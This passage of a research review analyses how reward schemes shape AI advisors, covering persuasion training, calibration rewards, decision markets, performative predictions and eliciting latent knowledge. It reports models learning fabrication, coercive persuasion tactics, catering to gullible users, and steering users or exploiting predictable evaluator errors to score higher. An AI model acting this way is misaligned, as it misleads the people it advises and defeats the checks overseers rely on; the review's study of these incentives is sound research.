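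Teaching the models to recognise fabrications brought their accuracy at that task close to 100% but hardly changed how often they used dishonest or coercive tactics. Deducting 0.3 from the reward for each such tactic cut the number of tactics by 57% for Qwen3-4B and 55% for Qwen3-8B. However, the models' effect on the juror grew by only about a quarter with the penalty, compared with 76% and 132% without it. The same model played the juror, detected the tactics and set the penalties, so part of the reduction may be due to tactics it failed to notice.

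The largest study with real people found a much smaller effect on accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. In one condition, a reward model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the system sent that reply. For two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Selecting replies this way left the models unchanged, so it optimized for persuasion less strongly than reinforcement learning would.

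Another method, training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, raised accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and did not significantly change persuasion. False claims seemed to contribute little to persuasion. Telling the largest Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The persuasive models made many factual claims and tended to get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore suspect that inaccuracy was a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause.

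Commercial training may produce larger changes. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reward for approval caused these changes.

### Approval now, weight later and a goal of influence

The theory of weighting rules concerns advisors whose reward is the weight they will hold in later rounds. These studies all rewarded models for their effect on the present listener instead. El and Zou's audiences made one choice at a time and kept no record of who had misled them. The Old Bailey juror heard several speeches, but the reward depended only on the juror's belief at the end of that trial. Delaying the shopper's rating until after the purchase rewards good advice on that purchase, whether or not the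 shopper comes back.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeated selection. Pairs of agents bid for a client's contract, then rewrote their instructions based on the result and bid again. One agent, based on a Qwen model with permission to deceive, won 12% of its contests before rewriting its instructions and 56% afterwards, and its bids contained more false claims. But each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and the underlying models did not change. Deception also had little room to become more common, because even without permission to deceive, agents had included a falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-round contests.

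An experiment that rewards models with weight in later rounds would be easy to design, because the theory predicts the size of the distortion. Researchers could train one copy of a model on its next-round weight under Bayesian averaging, which rewards bluffing, and another under Weighted-Score Update, which rewards honesty. If both copies exaggerated equally, the exaggeration would be a general habit rather than a response to the incentive.

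Training might also leave a model with a lasting goal of gaining influence, which it would pursue even where influence brought no reward. The evidence for this is weak. Fabrication learned in courtroom tasks carried over to house sales, but both tasks involved persuading the listener. Williams and colleagues' model treated gullible users differently, but only because those users gave it better ratings. Researchers could test for a goal of influence by having a model choose between pleasing the current user and being consulted again, in a setting where training had rewarded neither, but none of the studies did so.

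### Rewarding results

A developer can train an advisor that others follow without rewarding influence. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) rewards an advisor model for the quality of the final answer that another model produces with its help, so bad advice receives no reward even if the other model follows it. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), advisors were also trained on results, and the advised model followed most of their advice at least in part.

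Rewarding an advisor for the results of its advice costs more than rewarding it for matching a teacher's advice, but the cheaper reward may fail. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) tried the cheaper reward because running the advised agent took about four minutes and cost about a dollar per question. The reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74, but the advisor had learned to recommend the same tool for almost every question, and the agent's answers did not improve.

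For advisors that state probabilities, the developer can reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer and a confidence q. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that result. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

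p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true confidence, and the first is largest when it gives the answer most likely to be right. The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, the model could avoid any loss by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss would bring this problem back, even with the reward for correctness. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

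The table shows results after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several documents. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
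| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term removed almost all the overconfidence on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. But a model could reach a calibration error near zero by assigning 62% confidence to every answer. Its mean squared error would be 0.235, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone and 0.21 for the one trained with the Brier term. Most of the improvement could therefore come from lowering confidence in every answer, and only a small part requires distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

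On unfamiliar questions, the remaining error of 0.21 is large, and the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score but also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. Both methods need questions whose answers the developer can check, which excludes much of the advice people ask for.

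### How selection brings the incentive back

Damani and colleagues also used the trained model's confidence to choose among several of its answers to the same question. Accuracy improved as the number of answers grew, especially when each answer's vote was weighted by its confidence. This does not encourage exaggeration as long as training does not depend on which answer is chosen. If a developer later rewards the model for having its answers chosen, the model again has an incentive to exaggerate, because slightly overstating its confidence barely worsens its Brier score.

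Selection can also favour exaggeration without further training. If a router picks the most confident answer and the developer keeps whichever version of a model gets the most traffic, an overconfident version will survive.

Calibration training may also wear off if training on approval follows it. None of the studies above tested this, but Wei and colleagues tried something similar. Before the persuasion training, they taught Qwen3-4B to imitate honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini, which reduced its use of dishonest and coercive tactics by 45%. Once the reward depended only on persuading the juror, the model quickly returned to those tactics, though it remained somewhat more honest than models without that preparation. The penalty worked better because it applied throughout the persuasion training. A developer who wants calibrated advice should keep the Brier term until the end of training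 and choose which version to release by its score on fresh questions, not its popularity.

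## Advice that changes the outcome it is judged on

The truthful rules described so far score advisors on events that their reports cannot affect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956 and that most later work has kept it. But people usually ask for advice to act on it, and their actions affect what happens next.

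Suppose an advisor knows that action A has a 0.05 chance of success and action B has a 0.8 chance. The user takes whichever action has the higher forecast. The advisor earns a Brier score only for its forecast of that action, since nobody sees what the other would have led to. If the advisor is honest, the user takes B and the expected score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. If it is honest about A but reports that B is hopeless, the user takes A and the expected score is 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95. The advisor therefore scores higher by steering the user to the action that will probably fail, because that action's outcome is easier to predict. Its record would also look perfectly calibrated, because actions that it gives a 5% chance succeed 5% of the time and nobody tests what it says about B.

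The same problem affects decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and a firm takes the option with the best forecast. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that manipulating the forecasts for the other options costs nothing, because bets on those options are void. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and she expects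 to earn 0.11 in Brier score for correcting the solar forecast.

Her gain is the squared gap between the market's forecast and her belief, (2/3 − 1/3)². A trader paid for beating others therefore wants the company to take the option on which she disagrees with them most, whether or not it is good.

### Sometimes taking the worse action

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule makes honesty strictly best for an expert if the user always chooses the action by a fixed rule. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that randomness solves the problem if the user gives every action some chance of being taken and divides the score by the chance the chosen action had. Each action then contributes its full Brier score on average, as if the user had tried them all.

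If the user takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time, an honest advisor expects a score of 0.84 + 0.95 = 1.79. An advisor that calls B hopeless expects 0.20 + 0.95 = 1.15. Steering the user no longer helps the advisor, because its expected score does not depend on which action the user favours.

The user must sometimes take an action she believes is worse, which here lowers her chance of success from 80% to 72.5%. She could take the worse action only 1% of the time, but she would then have to multiply the score by 100 whenever she did. An aggregator that rewards advisors with weight would then face the same very large estimated losses as one that receives only one advisor's report per round. A doctor could also hardly justify giving a patient the worse treatment to keep an advisor honest.

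The user can read the forecasts first and then choose any probabilities above zero, as long as the advisors expect her to do so and to score them accordingly.

### A share in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020), the user can follow the advice every time. The advisor recommends an action and receives or buys shares in the user's success, so it benefits if the action succeeds.

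Suppose a share pays 1 if the action succeeds. The advisor can buy up to two shares, and the price rises steadily from 0 to 1 as it buys them. If it recommends B, it buys until the price reaches 0.8. It gets 1.6 shares for 0.64 and expects them to pay 1.28, for a profit of 0.64. If it recommended A, it could expect a profit of at most 0.0025. It therefore recommends B, and the amount it buys reveals its belief.

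This rule is equivalent to a Brier score plus a bonus of 1 when the action succeeds, minus a constant. With the bonus, honest advice in the example earns 1.64 and steering the user to A earns 1.00. A bonus of 0.2 would be enough in this example, but with any bonus below 1, an advisor would in some other cases prefer an action that is almost sure to fail.

This repair limits the information that the user can elicit. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected value to the user. It cannot reward an advisor for describing the risks accurately, because the advisor would then favour actions whose results are easy to predict. For example, the best action might lead to any of five outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action leads to one outcome for certain. On their quadratic score, a version of the Brier score, an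 honest forecast earns 0.2 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

Influence is a poor way to reward advisors under this rule. Under Weighted-Score Update (WSU), a bonus that every advisor receives cancels out, because only relative losses change the weights. If only the advisor that made the recommendation received the bonus, its rivals would lose weight whenever the user succeeded, so they would have a reason to want the user to fail. In their analysis of several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that no expert should be able to benefit from the project going badly. An operator would therefore have to give the bonus as money or as a separate training reward.

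### Scoring advisors against each other

Relative scoring has an advantage when two advisors know the same things. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, scores both advisors' predictions for the action taken and gives each advisor its own score minus the other's. An advisor then gains nothing by steering the user to a predictable failure, because its rival can predict the failure equally well.

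The user also follows what Hudson calls an optimistic rule, judging each action only by its most favourable forecast. If one advisor calls B hopeless and the other honestly reports 0.8, the user still takes B, and the first advisor's expected payoff is 0.20 − 0.84 = −0.64. Exaggerating A's chances to attract the user also fails, because the user then takes A and the exaggeration counts against the advisor. If both advisors called B hopeless, either could gain 0.64 by telling the truth. In every equilibrium, the user takes the best action and the advisors are honest about it. They have no incentive either to be honest or to lie about the other actions.

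With two advisors, WSU already changes the first advisor's weight in proportion to the difference between their scores, by −η·w_1·w_2·(ℓ_1 − ℓ_2). So the worked example overstates the danger for an aggregator that uses WSU with equally informed advisors.

The result depends on the advisors having the same beliefs. In the solar example, the optimistic rule would make the company choose solar because one forecast gives it a 2/3 chance, even if a better-informed trader honestly reported 1/3. The reward must also go to each advisor separately. If a developer trained two instances of one model on their combined reward, the total would always be zero, so neither instance would have an incentive to be honest.

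An advisor can also mislead with accurate probabilities by leaving out distinctions that matter. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes a firm deciding whether to replace its software. The firm values four outcomes, from exceeding the target to a major failure, at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected value |
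|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| New software | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

The firm should keep the old software. Suppose an advisor reports only the chances of "success" and "failure", which are 70% and 30% for the old software and 75% and 25% for the new. These figures are correct, but a firm that splits each probability evenly between the outcomes it covers would value the old software at 7.40 and the new at 7.75, so it would switch.

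Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can always make a single advisor choose the simplest adequate summary. Sometimes a summary with no detail is adequate, so the rule would have to give it the highest score, and the advisor would then offer it even when it was inadequate. They solve this by adding a second advisor. The first divides the outcomes into categories, and the second may split those categories further. Both earn more points for simplicity, but if the extra detail changes the firm's decision, the second advisor gains four points and the first loses four, which is more than an advisor can earn through simplicity. In equilibrium, the first advisor gives the simplest summary for which further detail would not change the decision, and the second repeats it.

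A variant lets the first advisor reply with further detail, so that the second advisor gets no reward for a misleading half-truth. If the firm already has honest probabilities, both versions only require it to check whether the detail changes its decision, not to observe an outcome. In one experiment, language models used the method to choose a small set of software tests that let a weaker judge tell which of two programs was better.

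### Forecasts that move the event

A forecast can change an event even when nobody is choosing between actions. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues write f(r) for the probability of the event after the advisor reports r. A report is honest in this setting if it is still right after people react to it, meaning f(r) = r.

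There may be several such reports. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all prove accurate, but with the formula given for f, none of them earns the best expected Brier score. Reporting 0.1 or 0.9 earns 0.91. The advisor does best by reporting that a run is certain, which earns 0.946. This report makes a run nearly certain but still exaggerates its probability, which rises only to 0.946.

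Influence distorts reports even when only one report is honest. Suppose each rise of ten percentage points in a forecast raises the chance that a port will close by two points, and the honest report is 0.7. The advisor's best report under the Brier score is 0.767, which makes the actual probability 0.713. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives a general formula for any best report strictly between 0 and 1:

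r − f(r) = slope of f × (r − 1/2)

The advisor pushes the event towards certainty because nearly certain events are easier to forecast. The error grows with the advisor's influence. If the advisor held only a tenth of the weight in a combined forecast and the others reported 0.7, the slope would be 0.02 instead of 0.2 and the error 0.004 instead of 0.053. An advisor that gains weight by forecasting honestly therefore has a stronger reason to misreport than it had before.

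Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five outcomes and random linear effects. In 948 cases, the distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities averaged 0.100.

For events with two outcomes, they prove that some scoring rule can make the error as small as the operator likes, provided the slope of f has a known limit. The rule rewards accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. If the slope can be as high as 1 and the permitted error is 0.01, their rule must lower the expected score about 130,000 times as much for a small misreport near 2/3 as for one near 1/2. A model trained on such a score might learn almost nothing about events with even odds. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can push the error below a limit that grows with the advisor's influence. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan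 (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no events, in a model that includes audits.

Changing how the advisor learns may be more practical. An operator can record outcomes, train the model to match them as if they were fixed, deploy it and repeat. In the port example, a first report of 0.5 leads to closures 66% of the time, a report of 0.66 leads to 69.2%, and the reports converge on 0.7. This training never rewards the model for changing the outcome. Reinforcement learning on live outcomes does, because it also reinforces reports that made events easier to predict.

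### Keeping the report out of the evaluation

When no clear outcome is available, an evaluator has to judge how good the advice was, and the advice may influence that judgment. For example, a language model might read a consultant's report, choose a plan and later judge whether the plan worked by the report's own account. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes settlement factorization, in which the advisor's report may influence the decision, but the evaluation that determines the advisor's reward has to come from other sources, such as hidden tests, later audits or other advisors' reports.

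Some influence will usually leak through, for instance because language models that act as judges tend to prefer their own writing. Della Penna proves that honest advice remains the best strategy if

γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is the least the advisor would lose from any misreport under a clean evaluation, D is the most it could gain from changing the decision itself, and L is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. The leakage ε is the most that the probability of any result can differ between the actual and clean evaluations. The factor of 2 is there because an advisor can gain both by influencing the evaluation with its report and by pandering to a bias the evaluator already has.

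Suppose payments range from 0 to 1, a misreport lowers the advisor's expected payment by at least 0.1, and the advisor would gain up to 0.04 from a different decision. The condition then holds if the leakage ε is below 0.03. Multiplying all payments by ten raises this limit to 0.048, and no multiple can raise it above 0.05. Larger payments can outweigh the advisor's interest in the decision but not its control over the evaluator, because they also make manipulating the evaluator more profitable. With the original payments and a leakage of 0.05, the operator has to use the clean evaluation in more than 40% of cases, chosen at random.

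Della Penna also shows why advisors should not be paid according to the group's decision. In one example, the decision depends on two yes-or-no facts, and k advisors have independent signals about each. If the signals are 70% accurate, misreporting costs an advisor at most 10% of the payment range when k is 11 and 0.14% when k is 51, because one report rarely changes the majority. If each advisor is instead paid for agreeing with the majority of the others who saw the same fact, misreporting costs 32% of the range when k is 11 and 40% when k is 51.

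Payment for agreement can also reward an advisor for going against its signal. Both facts in the example start with even odds, but if one answer had started at a probability of 0.8, an advisor with a signal against it would still think that answer 63% likely to be right. It would do better by naming that answer than by reporting its signal, as would the advisors who care about seeming able. Copies of one model would also earn payments for making the same mistakes, and Della Penna lists correlated and colluding advisors among the problems that factorization leaves unsolved.

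A clean evaluation also does not prevent steering. In the example with actions A and B, the Brier score uses the real outcome, so ε is zero, but calling B hopeless still raises the advisor's expected score by 0.11. The margin γ is negative, and an operator would first have to make it positive with one of the other repairs.

### Overstating to offset another advisor

An advisor may care more about getting the current combined forecast right than about its own future weight. If it believes an event has a probability of 0.6 and has the same weight as a rival that reports 0.4, it should report 0.8, which brings the average to 0.6.

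Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, study this motive in an advisor whose client may also ask a personal AI such as ChatGPT. The advisor can predict what the AI will say but does not know whether the client will ask. The client averages her initial estimate, the advisor's recommendation and, if she has it, the AI's, with weights in the ratio 1 : a : m. The advisor wants her final estimate to be as close as possible to a target, which may simply be the truth. Its best recommendation is

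target + (target − initial estimate)/a + Δ × (target − AI's answer)

The last term is the counteraction. Its strength is

Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p)

where p is the chance that the client consults the AI and t = m/(1 + a) is the AI's weight relative to everything else.

Suppose the advisor and the client both expect a shipment to be ten days late, the AI says six, p is 0.5, a is 1 and m is 2. Then t is 1 and Δ is 0.4, so the advisor says 11.6 days. The client then expects a delay of 8.4 days if she asks the AI and 10.8 if she does not. An honest recommendation would have led her to expect 8 or 10 days, respectively. Overstating reduces the average squared error from 2.0 to 1.6, but it misleads a client who relies on the advisor alone.

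The table gives Δ for a = 1.

| Chance of consulting the AI | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Counteraction always increases with the chance p that the client consults the AI. For a given p below 1, it is strongest when t = 1/√(1 − p), which is 1.41 for p = 0.5 and 2 for p = 0.75. If the client gives the AI little weight, the advisor has little to offset. If she gives it a lot of weight, the advisor can hardly change her estimate when she consults the AI, so the main effect of overstating is the harm it does when she doesn't.

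In the model, the client takes the recommendation at face value. A client who expected the advisor to overstate would discount the recommendation, as the judges of reputation do. A proper score on the advisor's own recommendation would also discourage overstating, because being 1.6 days off adds 2.56 to the expected squared error.

Liu and Sinchaisri tested counteraction in a forecasting game with 69 participants. Their fixed policy was designed to offset the personal AI's error if people weighted the two recommendations equally and ignored their own first guess. It reduced the average error compared with unadjusted advice but did not eliminate it, partly because participants gave their first guess about a third of the weight. The researchers programmed the policy, so the experiment shows how people respond to counteraction but not whether an AI advisor would learn it.

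### Questions whose answers nobody sees

Some advice concerns facts that the user never observes, such as whether a program contains a subtle flaw. The problem of training an AI to report what it believes about such facts is called eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues treat it as a problem of generalisation. A scoring rule rewards honesty only on the questions it is applied to, so the model has to stay honest on these other questions without a reward.

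They begin with cases in which someone can check the answer. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen because he cannot see whether a player is offside. If an infallible video review rewards every correct call, the referee does best by making the call he thinks is most likely to be right, even if the linesmen have misled him. Rewarding accuracy therefore rewards honesty, whether or not the advisor's beliefs are correct. If a sufficiently capable advisor has information that settles the question, its honest answer is also the true one.

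A fallible checker may still reward honesty if its mistakes are unpredictable. Suppose it gets one verdict in ten wrong at random. An advisor that believes "offside" is 70% likely to be correct expects the checker to rule "offside" 66% of the time, so it still says "offside". But an advisor that reports probabilities and is Brier-scored against those verdicts would report 0.66 instead of 0.7. An operator who knows the error rate can correct for this.

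Predictable mistakes by the checker are worse. If it always approves a recognisable kind of faulty code, the advisor gets more reward by approving that code too. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that can be learned during training, every agent that is fully capable at the training task will report what the evaluator would believe instead of its own belief.

Their impossibility theorem, mentioned at the outset, also covers an engineer who labels every training example correctly but later faces code whose flaws are too subtle for her. The theorem shows only that training *may* teach a model to report what she would conclude, not how likely this is. It also assumes that the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well, so it might not apply to a method that examined the model's internal workings or happened to favour honest answers.

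The proofs assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. The results about capable agents also assume that an answer affects only the agent's reward, so they do not apply to the advice discussed in the rest of this section.

An operator can narrow the gap by paying for a thorough check on a random sample of the hard questions, provided the model cannot tell which questions will be checked. For example, a panel of specialists given a week might find a flaw that one engineer would miss in an hour's review. The operator cannot do this for questions that nobody can answer reliably at any price.
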